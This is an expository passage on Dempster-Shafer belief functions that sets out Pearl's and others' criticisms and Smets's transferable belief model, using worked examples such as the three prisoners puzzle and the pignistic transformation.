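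Call the events a, b and c. Since each has belief 0, no single element has mass. Since Pl({a}) = 1/2, the belief in {b, c} is 1/2. Neither b nor c has mass alone, so {b, c} itself must have a mass of 1/2. By the same argument, {a, c} and {a, b} must each have a mass of 1/2. The three pairs then have a total mass of 3/2, so the mass on the whole frame would have to be 1 − 3/2 = −1/2.

Pearl admits that people seldom know bounds as neat as these, so he adds more ordinary cases. Suppose two coins are each fair, but nobody knows whether a hidden mechanism links them. Each of the four joint results has a probability between 0 and 1/2, so its lower bound is 0. The first coin landing heads, the first landing tails, the second landing heads and the second landing tails each have probability 1/2, and each covers two joint results. A belief function would therefore need a mass of 1/2 on each of these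 four pairs, for a total of 2, but masses must sum to 1.

Conditional probabilities without base rates cause the same trouble, and Pearl considers this the most serious failure because he thinks people store most of their general knowledge in this form. Suppose a patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, a certain complication follows hepatitis with probability 0.9 and cirrhosis with probability 0.7, and nobody knows how common the two diseases are. The probability of the complication is then at least 0.7, and the probability of its absence is at least 0.1. The probability that the patient has either hepatitis with the complication or cirrhosis without it is at least 0.3, and the probability of either hepatitis without it or cirrhosis with it is at least 0.1. Each of the four combinations of disease and complication could have probability 0, so a belief function would have to assign these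 four lower bounds as masses to pairs of combinations. The bounds add up to 1.2, but masses must add up to 1.

Designers of expert systems got around this by turning each rule into a plain statement with a mass. "If hepatitis, then the complication" became a mass of 0.9 on "no hepatitis, or the complication". If the analyst does the same for cirrhosis and combines the two by Dempster's rule, belief in the complication is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is lower than its probability under either disease. Greater detail makes the result worse, since dividing cirrhosis into two types and giving each the same 0.7 lowers the belief to 0.441.

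Shafer answers that bounds are also cruder than sets of distributions, since many sets share the same bounds, so a method should not be rejected just because it cannot express everything. Greater expressive power makes calculation harder, and an analyst may not need it. He and Rajendra Srivastava also held that statistical evidence is not the kind that belief functions handle most naturally. Pearl similarly finds belief functions good for describing one item of evidence about one case but poor for expressing general rules with exceptions. The expert systems of the 1980s relied on such rules, so his objection applies to much of what engineers were then doing with the theory.

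### The three prisoners with an unknown guard

In the puzzle of Art, Bob and Carl, a lottery picks the victim. Conditioning on "the victim is not Carl" leaves out how the guard came to name Carl. The critics add the guard's statement to the frame so that the calculation can account for it.

The frame then has four elements, each a pair of victim and name: (Art, "Bob"), (Art, "Carl"), (Bob, "Carl") and (Carl, "Bob"). The guard can choose which name to give only if Art is the victim. The lottery puts 1/3 on the set {(Art, "Bob"), (Art, "Carl")}, 1/3 on (Bob, "Carl") and 1/3 on (Carl, "Bob"). The first 1/3 is not divided between its two pairs, because nobody knows how the guard chooses.

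If the guard names Carl, Dempster's conditioning moves the first 1/3 to (Art, "Carl"), keeps the 1/3 on (Bob, "Carl") and discards the rest. After normalisation, the belief and plausibility that Art is the victim are both 1/2. By symmetry, they are also both 1/2 if the guard names Bob.

Let q be the probability that the guard names Carl when Art is the victim. If the guard names Carl, the probability that Art is the victim is (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3), or q/(1 + q). If the guard names Bob, it is (1 − q)/(2 − q).

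| Guard's habit when Art is the victim | Art's risk if the guard names Carl | Art's risk if the guard names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Always names Bob (q = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chooses at random (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always names Carl (q = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bounds with q unknown | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's conditioning | exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 |

No guard's habits could produce the Dempster row, because if naming Carl raises Art's risk to 1/2, naming Bob must lower it to 0. Pearl also objects to the precision of the answer. Before the guard spoke, the gap between belief and plausibility for what he would say reflected ignorance of his habits. Afterwards, belief and plausibility for Art's risk are equal, as if someone had measured those habits.

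Fagin and Halpern explain the 1/2 using a process that first picks a focal set with probability equal to its mass, then picks an element of that set in some unknown way. Dempster's conditioning on B gives the right bounds if the second step always picks an element of B when the set contains one. In the puzzle, this means that the guard says "Carl" whenever he can. Anyone who hears "Bob" and conditions in the same way assumes that the guard says "Bob" whenever he can, so the assumption about the guard depends on his answer.

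Defenders of belief functions disagree on how to reply. Shafer rejects the 1/2, but blames how Art gets his information. He argues that in strict probability theory, conditioning is legitimate only under a protocol, a set of rules fixing in advance what one might learn and when. Without evidence about how the guard chooses, a Bayesian has no good argument either, because q = 1/2 is made up. He adds that the lottery's chances determine the answer itself, unlike the chances that Betty is reliable. Dempster's rule therefore needs an unbiased message, which the guard does not give.

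Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning with Belief Functions"* argues that this distinction is hard to test. If the three masses of 1/3 had come from three incriminating clues, one against each prisoner, Shafer's condition would seem to allow Dempster's rule, and the paradox would return. Pearl also says that Bayesians never denied the need for protocols, and that a reasonable guess about the guard is better than pretending there is nothing to guess.

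Smets accepted the 1/2. In his 1992 answer to Pearl, he said his model had no link to any underlying probability, so conflicting with probability bounds was no objection to it. He interpreted the 1/2 as the belief that Art will die whatever a hostile Nature does, where the most hostile case is a guard who names Carl whenever he can. Pearl replied that the plausibility should then come from the most favourable guard, who gives Art a risk of 0. Dempster's conditioning gives 1/2 for both the belief and the plausibility.

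In his strongest argument against Smets, Pearl increases the number of guards. Suppose that Art asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and that all of them name Carl. Anyone would begin to suspect that none of them could name Bob, yet Dempster's conditioning still puts Art's risk at 1/2. If each guard chooses at random when he could name either Bob or Carl, Art's risk is 1/1,025 after ten guards have named Carl. But the bounds do no better than Dempster's rule if nothing is known about the guards. All 1,000 might always name Carl when they can, so the upper bound stays at 1/2. The intuition depends on assuming that some of the guards would have named Bob if they could, and neither method includes that assumption.

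### A conditioning rule for bounds

Fagin and Halpern propose to condition a belief function by conditioning every compatible distribution and taking the lowest and highest results. They prove that this needs no search through the distributions:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)]

To see why, let x be the probability of A ∩ B and y the probability of not-A ∩ B. The conditional probability of A given B is x/(x + y), which is smallest when x is as small and y as large as possible. A single distribution can achieve both. It assigns to not-A ∩ B the mass of every set that intersects it, and to A ∩ B only the mass of sets contained in A ∩ B. Fagin and Halpern also prove that the resulting lower bound is always a belief function, and note that the formula was already in Dempster's 1967 paper, obscured by its notation. *A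 geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) calls the method credal conditioning.

In the three prisoners problem, (Art, "Carl") has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, while (Bob, "Carl") has belief and plausibility both equal to 1/3. The rule gives Art's risk a lower bound of 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0 and an upper bound of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, which is the same range that results from letting q vary.

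The two rules also give different results for the combined mass function from the running example, which puts 0.375 on {a}, 0.25 on {b}, 0.225 on {a, b} and 0.15 on the frame. When a is found to be false, Dempster's conditioning raises the belief in b to 0.76. The Fagin-Halpern rule raises it only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 0.625, because the 0.225 on {a, b} might all have belonged to a and been ruled out with it. Both rules give b a plausibility of 1.

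Under the new rule, unlike Dempster's, conditioning in two steps can give a different result from conditioning once. Suppose a belief function on a frame of four answers puts mass 1/3 on each of {a}, {b, d} and {c, d}, and someone learns first that d is false and then that c is false. Conditioning once on {a, b} gives a a belief of 1/2. Conditioning first on {a, b, c} gives a a belief of 1/3 and b a plausibility of 1/2, and then conditioning on {a, b} gives a a belief of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. The two intermediate numbers come from different distributions, one with c at its highest probability and one with c at its lowest, but the second step combines them as if a single distribution could produce both. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* avoids this by keeping the whole set of distributions and conditioning each member, but then the belief function no longer represents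 what the analyst knows.

Shafer doubts that order should be irrelevant in general, since a protocol fixes the order in which people learn things. Pearl counts dependence on order as a real defect for a system that must process evidence as it arrives. He also points out that the rule has no version for uncertain evidence. The obvious extension, conditioning on each possibility and averaging the results, would leave a belief of 1/2 in A after evidence that is half for A and half against it, whatever the belief was before.

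### Reasoning by cases

Pearl's deeper complaint about the prisoners concerns a principle of ordinary reasoning. If a person would believe A to degree 0.7 on learning B, and to degree 0.9 on learning that B is false, then the person's belief in A now should lie between the two. As a minimum,

Bel(A) ≥ the smaller of Bel(A | B) and Bel(A | not-B)

Dempster's conditioning violates this rule. Art's belief that he is the victim is 1/3 now, and will be 1/2 whichever name he hears. Suppose that he would sit quietly at a risk of 1/3 but try to escape at 1/2. Then he should try to escape as soon as he knows that the guard will speak. He would even pay for the guard's answer, though he already knows that he will try to escape whatever it is. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage called the corresponding rule for choices the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose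 the same action whatever an experiment showed should choose it without the experiment.

Under the Fagin-Halpern rule, the lower bound on A is never below the smaller of its lower bounds given B and given not-B. If both conditional bounds are at least 0.7, every compatible distribution gives A a probability of at least 0.7 in each case, and therefore at least 0.7 overall.

Shafer replies that the principle is compelling only when a person knows that the next thing learned will be B or not-B. When information is unplanned, the hypothetical result of conditioning on B matters much less. This is fair for most everyday evidence, but Art knows that he will hear one of two names. Wilson and Enrique Ruspini's group at SRI International pointed out that bounds also give odd results, since Art's risk starts at exactly 1/3 and spreads to the range from 0 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. Pearl concedes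 this but notes that 1/3 lies inside the later range, so a person can still choose consistent numbers from the bounds, which is impossible with Dempster's conditioning.

Normalisation does not cause the violation. In another of Pearl's examples, Peter will toss a fair coin to guess whether Mary's sandwich is ham or turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Neither side of the coin guarantees a win, so Paul's belief that he will win is 0. Learning that the sandwich is ham would raise his belief to 1/2, and so would learning that it is turkey. Nothing in the calculation conflicts, so K is 0 throughout.

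Smets defended results of this kind with an example. One of three killers will strike, nobody knows who chooses him or how, and each picks his weapon independently, a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three pick one. Once the killer's name is known, the belief is 0.2, whoever he is. The 0.008 makes sense if someone who likes knives might choose the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl considers the case where we know the killer was chosen first. Then 0.2 is plainly right, but he can find no way to express this in the model, which would have to represent the weapon as independent of a choice whose probabilities nobody knows.

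### The boxer and the wrestler

The statistician Andrew Gelman published a related puzzle in 2006 about the toss of a fair coin and a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. We know nothing about the fight, and neither event influences the other. A friend who knows both results tells us that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

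With belief functions, the coin toss gives mass 1/2 to the set {heads and boxer, heads and wrestler} and 1/2 to {tails and boxer, tails and wrestler}. The fight adds a vacuous mass function, which changes nothing. Conditioning on the friend's report moves the first 1/2 to "heads and boxer" and the second to "tails and wrestler", with no conflict. The belief that the boxer won rises from 0 to 1/2, and the plausibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

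Let p be the unknown probability that the boxer wins. The probability of heads and the boxer is p/2, and that of tails and the wrestler is (1 − p)/2. Given the report, the probability that the boxer won is (p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p. The report therefore gives no information about the fight, since p can still be anything from 0 to 1. But the probability of heads is now also p, so a coin that was certainly fair has become as uncertain as the fight. The Fagin-Halpern formula gives no answer here because it requires the prior belief in the friend's report to be above 0. The belief function assigns the report a belief of 0, although its probability is exactly 1/2 because the coin and the fight are independent.

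Gelman regards both outcomes as faulty, because one method spreads ignorance about the fight too far and the other removes it entirely. The report requires the coin and the fight to have the same probability, so one of them has to change. A Bayesian who gave the boxer 0.7 beforehand would end with 0.7 for both the boxer and heads, which is consistent with the bounds. This makes it easier to accept that ignorance spreads to the coin than that ignorance about the fight disappears.

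A defender can call the 1/2 and 1/2 harmless only when the other evidence gives a complete probability distribution for the fight, which combination with them leaves unchanged. Suppose instead that the other evidence gives the boxer a belief of 0.7 and leaves 0.3 on the whole frame. Combining it with the friend's report raises the belief in the boxer to 0.77 and lowers the plausibility from 1 to 0.77, although the report was no evidence about the fight.

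### The probability that the evidence proves a claim

If Bel(A) is not a lower bound on the probability of A, it needs another interpretation, and Pearl suggests the probability that A is provable. In this interpretation, one of several sets of assumptions holds, and each set has its own probability. Bel(A) is the total probability of the sets that logically imply A. Dempster's rule then computes the probability that the evidence proves A, given that the evidence is consistent.

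*Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999), a mailing-list message, illustrates the idea with a school timetable. A teacher reports an 80% chance that he will be unable to teach on Mondays and Thursdays. Suppose that every workable timetable without him on those days puts a colleague on Tuesday evening, but only some of those with him do. The colleague's belief that she will teach on Tuesday evening is then 0.8, the probability that she will have to, and the plausibility is 1. If she dislikes Tuesdays and means to talk her way out of them, she needs the belief of 0.8 rather than an ordinary probability of being assigned to Tuesday.

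Pearl thinks the probability that the evidence proves a hypothesis is the wrong number for most decisions. A technician repairing a circuit wants to know how probable it is that a component has failed. The probability that the readings prove the failure can be much lower, and replacing parts on that basis would leave many faulty ones in place. Pearl looked for applications where people want the probability of provability and where normalising is justified. In planning, people sometimes care about what they will be forced to do, but the constraints may be inconsistent, so there is no reason to normalise. In diagnosis, the evidence must be consistent because something did happen, but people want to know what is true, not what can be proved. The only case he found that meets both conditions is retrospective, when someone asks years later how probable it is that a past decision was unavoidable.

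Shafer accepts the arithmetic but dislikes the name "probability of provability". Although witnesses like Betty are reliable nine times in ten, listening to them will not necessarily prove nine times in ten that a limb fell, since most of them talk about other things. Pearl answers that the proof always depends on what Betty said, so the name need not give that impression. Shafer's broader reply is again that there may be no probability of truth to use instead.

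Leaving out the prior probability can matter a great deal. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 1989) gives two examples, based on Shafer's own model stories, that produce the same belief function but different Bayesian probabilities. The same can happen with Betty's testimony. On the earlier assumptions, with limbs falling on 1 car in 100, the probability that a limb fell is about 0.16 after her report. If limbs fall on 1 car in 2, it is 0.95. The belief is 0.9 in both cases, so in the first it is far above the probability, although the bounds reading treats it as a lower bound. Someone deciding whether to leave work and inspect the car needs at least a rough idea of which case applies.

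### Tests against frequencies

Lemmer asked whether belief functions built from counts remain consistent with them. In *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, he imagines an urn of balls, each of type a, b or c. Type a is light and the others are heavy, while types a and b are red and type c is blue. One sensor measures weight and another measures colour, both without error. Each sensor's mass function records the share of balls that give each reading, so its beliefs and plausibilities are correct bounds on the share of each type.

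When Dempster's rule combines the two belief functions, the result no longer bounds the true probabilities. If each type makes up a third of the balls, the weight sensor has m1({a}) = 1/3 and m1({b, c}) = 2/3, and the colour sensor has m2({a, b}) = 2/3 and m2({c}) = 1/3. Multiplying the masses gives 2/9 to a, 4/9 to b and 2/9 to c, with a conflict of 1/9. After normalisation, a gets 1/4, b gets 1/2 and c gets 1/4, but the true probability of each is 1/3.

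The conflict stands for balls that are light and blue, and the urn has none. Accurate sensors that look at the same ball can't be independent in the sense the rule requires, because independent sensors would sometimes contradict each other. Lemmer shows that the rule would be right for an urn filled another way, where someone labels the balls at random for each sensor, throws away those with contradictory labels, and only then gives each remaining ball a type that fits both labels. He concludes that anyone who has accurately studied a population can't use the rule on it, and that its results can't be used to calculate expected gains.

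Voorbraak's example has the same structure, with masses of 1/2 in place of the thirds. If those masses were counts from Lemmer's sensors, half the balls would be a and half would be c. The rule would give 1/3 to b, although the urn would contain no balls of that type.

Lemmer's argument succeeds against anyone who uses population shares as masses, and he cites applications that appear to do so. It does not apply to the case the rule was made for. When someone draws a ball and the sensors report "heavy" and "red", each report is a logical mass function, and combining them gives b with certainty, which is correct every time. Shafer warned against combining two belief functions that both come from the chances of the outcome itself. His warning rules out combining masses based on population shares but allows combining the sensor reports. *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer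 Theory*, a MITRE Corporation paper, finds a similar mismatch with the law of total probability in another case with conflict, and on that ground doubts that the rule's results are probabilities in general.

Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, which dates from 1994, argues that the theory contradicts itself, drawing on four claims from Shafer's 1976 book. The claims are that the chance of H is the long-run share of outcomes that favour H, that the chance becomes the degree of belief when it is known, that weights of evidence from separate sources add together, and that Dempster's rule is the right way to combine evidence.

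Suppose each outcome gives a mass of 0.1 to H or to not-H, and 60% of outcomes favour H. The rule gives H a belief of 0.89 after 100 outcomes and almost exactly 1 after 1,000, whereas by the first two claims the belief should settle at 0.6. When favourable and unfavourable outcomes have equal weights, repeated combination always converges to 0, 1/2 or 1, depending only on which side, if either, has the majority. A favourable share of 0.51 therefore leads to certainty, as does a share of 0.99.

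Wang's calculation is right, but a Bayesian would also become certain under these conditions. If H is a fixed fact and each outcome is independent evidence that slightly favours one side, a steady 60% majority should settle whether H is true. A final belief of 0.6 would be right for a different question, whether the next outcome will favour H. So the second claim, that a known chance is a limiting case of belief in H built up from evidence, is the one to give up. Wang considers doing this by making the possible chances themselves the elements of the frame, as Shafer had done for statistical problems. The objection is then that probability no longer appears as a special case of belief, and that the analyst must list the possible chances in advance. This seriously weakens the claim that the theory generalises probability, but the rule itself remains consistent.

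### Two views of belief functions

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace most of these paradoxes to a confusion between two uses of the same mathematics. On one view, a belief function is a generalised probability that gives bounds on how likely events are. Updating it on new information with the Fagin-Halpern rule makes sense, but combining two such functions by Dempster's rule does not. On the other view, a belief function represents a piece of evidence, which turns one probability distribution into another. Two of these functions can sensibly be combined, and Dempster's rule is a suitable way to do it.

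The three prisoners problem shows how the second view works when something is known about the guard. Suppose he tosses a coin beforehand to decide which name he would prefer to give. If he preferred Carl and says "Carl", Art learns only that the victim is Art or Bob. If he preferred Bob but says "Carl", he could not name Bob, so Bob is the victim. The statement is therefore evidence with mass 1/2 on {Art, Bob} and 1/2 on {Bob}. Combining it by Dempster's rule with the lottery's 1/3 for each man gives Art 1/6 and Bob 1/3 before normalisation, and 1/3 and 2/3 after it, which is the Bayesian answer. Combining the statements of ten such guards reduces Art's risk to 1/1,025, in line with Pearl's intuition.

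The paradoxical 1/2 arises when the analyst puts all the mass on {Art, Bob}. This treats the guard as certain to prefer Carl and ignores the evidence from his silence about Bob. If nobody knows the guard's preference, there is no reason on the second view to choose any particular mass function for his statement, and the answer should be the range from 0 to 1/2.

This division between generalised probability and evidence explains why Dempster's rule fails on Lemmer's counts, which are generalised probabilities, but works for Shafer's witnesses and coded messages. The analyst has to decide which kind each belief function is, because the numbers don't show it. Smets would reject both kinds, since he wanted degrees of belief that are neither bounds on probabilities nor a means of updating them.

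Pearl accepts that belief functions can help in combining evidence, but he doubts that they are needed even there. If the evidence will eventually be combined with a probability distribution, only the plausibilities of single elements affect the result, and those can be multiplied directly. He suggests a more modest use, in which a witness or an expert could report a belief function, and someone would then convert it into a likelihood and combine it with what else is known. This could suit such reports because people who say that they are 50% sure of something usually mean that the evidence favours it, and a mass of 0.5 on the claim with 0.5 on the whole frame expresses this better than a probability of 0.5.

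## The transferable belief model and pignistic probabilities

Philippe Smets changed the theory to answer two kinds of criticism. Yager, Dezert and others object that normalisation hides conflict, so Smets stopped normalising and kept the conflict as mass on the empty set. Pearl and others compare belief functions with bounds on an unknown probability, but Smets replied that no such probability need exist until somebody has to bet. He called his version the transferable belief model because, when new information rules out some elements of a set, the set's mass transfers to the subset that remains.

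### Holding beliefs and betting on them

*The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) distinguishes two levels of belief. At the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), a belief function represents what a person believes. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet), a probability distribution represents those beliefs when the person uses them to make a decision. Smets accepts the standard argument that a bettor needs probabilities, since someone whose odds break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. He denies that this argument applies to a person who holds an opinion without betting on it.

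Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, illustrates the difference with a witness of reliability 0.7 who says that a killer is male. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the two sexes gets 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, while the belief in Smets's model is 0.7. Smets would include the other 0.15 only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that is half male. If the listener has to bet, Smets's model divides the uncommitted 0.3 equally between the sexes, which also gives 0.85. Smets would then place the same bet as the Bayesian, but he uses the 0.85 only for betting.

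Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a paper from 1990, argues for keeping belief functions separate from the probabilities used to make decisions, because the two levels lead to different decisions once new evidence arrives. He wants the belief function to be updated on the evidence first and then converted to probabilities. In the murder case, with a belief mass of 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on all three suspects, an alibi for Peter leaves 0.8 on John and 0.2 on {John, Mary}, which gives John a betting probability of 0.9. Converting before the alibi and then conditioning the probabilities gives him 0.875.

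Smets's example of a broken circuit shows how strictly he avoids assuming underlying probabilities. One circuit in a machine has failed, and it came from either factory A, whose circuits are green, or factory B, whose circuits are white or pink. The initial belief in each factory is 0.5. A sensor then reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Dempster's conditioning leaves both beliefs at 0.5, which Smets thinks is right because the colour had nothing to do with the failure. A Bayesian who divided factory B's half equally between white and pink would raise the probability of factory A to 2/3. If the share of pink circuits from factory B is unknown, the probability of factory A could be anything from 0.5 to 1.

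Smets argues that the share of pink circuits is irrelevant to the broken circuit because nobody drew it at random. This defence is weak for anyone who knows something about the colours. If 99 of every 100 circuits from factory B were pink, the sensor's report would be strong evidence for factory A.

### The rule without normalisation

Smets's combination rule stops before the last step of Dempster's, so the products of clashing pairs stay on the empty set:

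m(A) = Σ m1(B) · m2(C), over pairs with B ∩ C = A, for every A including ∅

In the running example, the combined masses are 0.30 on {a}, 0.20 on {b}, 0.18 on {a, b}, 0.12 on Θ and 0.20 on ∅. Mass on the empty set does not count towards belief or plausibility, so Bel({a}) is 0.30, Pl({a}) is 0.60, and belief in the whole frame is 0.80 instead of 1. The order of combination still makes no difference. The rule also gives a result when K = 1, which is a mass of 1 on the empty set. Smets interprets this as complete contradiction.

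In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, which dates from 1992, Smets (2013) says that examples like Zadeh's made him give up normalisation, after a discussion with Zadeh and Yager in 1980. He gives two arguments for doing so. In the first, he takes plausibility to mean the greatest support that a set could ever come to have. If someone learns that a is false in the running example, the 0.30 on {a} moves to the empty set, and the plausibility of {b, c} stays at 0.50. Normalising would double it to 1, above its supposed maximum. Smets admits that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility.

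His second argument concerns mixtures. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two mass functions a person adopts, one with 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on {c}, the other with all its mass on {b}. Before the toss, the mixture has 0.25 on {a}, 0.25 on {c} and 0.5 on {b}. The person then learns that c is false. Smets requires conditioning the mixture to give the same result as conditioning each mass function and then mixing them. Without normalisation, both routes give 0.25 on {a}, 0.5 on {b} and 0.25 on the empty set. With normalisation, conditioning the mixture gives 1/3 on {a} and 2/3 on {b}, but conditioning first and then mixing gives 1/2 on each. Smets proves that no redistribution of the conflict satisfies his requirement.

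Smets's requirement is too strong. All the masses in this example are ordinary probabilities, and a Bayesian would treat the falsity of c as evidence about the coin. The first mass function assigned 1/2 to c and the second assigned it 0, so the probability that the coin chose the first falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the answer of 1/3 and 2/3 is correct. The requirement would rule out ordinary conditional probability along with normalisation, so the better reasons for Smets's rule are the uses of the mass on the empty set.

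### What the mass on the empty set means

Smets gives the mass on the empty set two possible meanings. One is that the truth lies outside the frame, which he calls the open-world assumption. People can list only the possibilities they have thought of, and by using the list they implicitly assume that it contains the truth. Support for anything they left out then ends up on the empty set.

For example, suppose in the murder case that a second witness heard a high voice, that only Mary has one, and that the investigator puts 0.7 on {Mary}. Combining the two reports leaves 0.56 on the empty set, 0.24 on {Peter, John}, 0.14 on {Mary} and 0.06 on all three. If the investigator had also considered a stranger, a man with a high voice, the first report would have supported {Peter, John, stranger} and the second {Mary, stranger}. Only the stranger is in both sets, so he would have received the 0.56.

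The other meaning is that the list is complete but a source is wrong. The mass on the empty set then measures the contradiction in the evidence, and the larger it is, the more seriously the person should reconsider that evidence. Smets advises discounting or dropping the least reliable source. He sets no threshold for acceptable conflict, and he says deciding how to revise the evidence requires information from outside the model.

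Combining the two doctors' opinions would leave a mass of 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets interprets this as nearly complete contradiction, with almost no support for any diagnosis. He would go back to the doctors, discount one or both of them, or ask whether the patient has a disease that neither had listed. The model does not determine which of these responses is right, so his position is close to that of the defenders of Dempster's rule, who also want the analyst to correct the inputs. In his model, however, the conflict can prompt the correction after the combination.

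Others doubt that the mass on the empty set measures conflict at all. In *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, Martin notes that people generally treat it as conflict but holds that it isn't really. Combining two identical probability distributions can already put some mass there. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* adds that this mass never shrinks as sources are added and tends to 1 after many combinations. Twenty independent sources that all give 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b would leave 0.88 on the empty set, although they agree completely.

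### From beliefs to betting probabilities

When a decision is due, the pignistic transformation divides the mass of each focal set equally among its elements and rescales the result:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / ( |A| · (1 − m(∅)) ), over all sets A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of elements in A. The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Set | Mass | Share for a | Share for b | Share for c |
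|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| {b} | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Θ | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Divided by 0.80 | 1 | 0.5375 | 0.4125 | 0.05 |

Starting from the normalised masses (0.375, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.15) gives the same three probabilities, because normalising first never changes BetP. A critic can therefore object that Smets has only postponed normalisation. He divides by the same 1 − K as Dempster when betting, and BetP gives the tumour a probability of 1 unless someone has revised the doctors' reports.

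The objection is correct about the bet, but delaying normalisation gives the analyst a chance to stop before making it. Seeing a mass of 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set gives the analyst a reason to go back to the sources, which seeing only a belief of 1 does not. After discounting both doctors to a reliability of 0.9, BetP gives meningitis and concussion 0.486 each and the tumour 0.027. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule could get the same warning by recording K beside the normalised result, since the two records contain the same information, but Smets's rule makes that information harder to lose.

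Conflict between reports can itself be useful information. When several sensors report on several objects, a high conflict between two reports suggests that they concern different objects. In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of his own work, Smets describes a 2001 paper with Ayoun that uses the mass on the empty set to match sensors with the sources they have detected. In that application, normalising each pair of reports would discard this mass.

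The division also needs care under the open-world assumption. In the murder case with two witnesses, it turns the remaining 0.44 into betting probabilities of about 0.32 each for Peter and John and 0.36 for Mary. These odds are sensible if the murderer is one of the three, or if the bookmaker cancels all bets when the murderer is someone else. They would be bad for an unconditional bet on Mary, because most of the evidence may point to a stranger.

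### Smets's derivation

Smets credits Dubois and Prade, and P. M. Williams, with suggesting in 1982 that mass be divided equally, and says that nobody had justified it. In the example he uses to justify it, two friends, G and J, will toss a fair coin, and the winner will come to your home for a drink. You can buy only one drink, coke, wine or beer, and you have a belief function about what each friend would want.

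Each friend has a probability of 1/2 of coming, so you can work out betting probabilities for the visitor's choice either by converting each belief function into probabilities and averaging the results, or by averaging the belief functions first and converting the average. Smets requires both ways to give the same answer. Suppose you put 0.6 on wine for G and 0.4 on the set of all three drinks, and for J you know only that it will be wine or beer. Dividing each mass equally among the drinks in its set gives G probabilities of 0.733 for wine and 0.133 for each other drink, and J probabilities of 0.5 for wine and 0.5 for beer. Their average is 0.617 for wine, 0.317 for beer and 0.067 for coke. The averaged mass function has 0.3 on wine, 0.5 on {wine, beer} and 0.2 on all three, and dividing its masses equally gives the same probabilities.

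The general condition is linearity. If a person has belief function 1 with probability α and belief function 2 otherwise, the betting probabilities must be α times those of the first plus (1 − α) times those of the second. Smets adds two conditions that he considers hard to dispute. The first, anonymity, requires that relabelling the elements of the frame only relabels the probabilities. The second requires that an impossible event have probability 0.

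For mass functions with nothing on the empty set, the formula follows in three steps.

1. Any mass function is a mixture of logical mass functions, one for each focal set A, with weights m(A). By linearity, it is enough to know the betting probabilities for each logical mass function.
2. If all the mass is on A, the elements outside A are impossible and get 0.
3. Exchanging two elements of A leaves this mass function unchanged, so by anonymity they have the same probability, and each element of A gets 1/|A|.

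Adding up the weighted results gives BetP, the only conversion that satisfies all the conditions. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), which Smets wrote in 1994, even says that any other probability function would make the agent's betting irrational.

The proof does not extend to the division by 1 − m(∅). In the earlier example with the coin, after c turned out to be false, one mass function had 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on the empty set, and the other had everything on {b}. Converted separately, the first gives a probability of 1 for a and the second gives 1 for b, so averaging them gives 1/2 each. Converting an equal mixture of the two mass functions gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. Linearity fails when the two states of belief contain different amounts of conflict. Smets's 1990 version had no such division, and its probabilities were guaranteed to add up to 1 only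 if the frame was certain to contain the truth.

### Which premises a critic can reject

The argument for the pignistic transformation depends mostly on linearity, which for years critics could call an arbitrary choice. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory, which says to choose the act with the highest probability-weighted average value, must also accept linearity. The connection is plausible, because a person who uses expected utility values a prospect that depends on a coin toss as the average of its two branches. But Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, find his derivation technical and not very compelling.

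A critic can also accept linearity and still avoid equal division. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) explains how the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray applied the usual axioms of expected utility directly to belief functions. The value of an act is then a mass-weighted average over focal sets, so mixtures behave exactly as Smets wants. The axioms do not determine the value of an uncertain set of outcomes. An optimist may value it near its best outcome and a pessimist near its worst, whereas BetP always takes the plain average. So Smets's conclusion also needs the premise that a single probability distribution, fixed before anyone knows the stakes, must govern every bet, and Jaffray's approach does not assume this.

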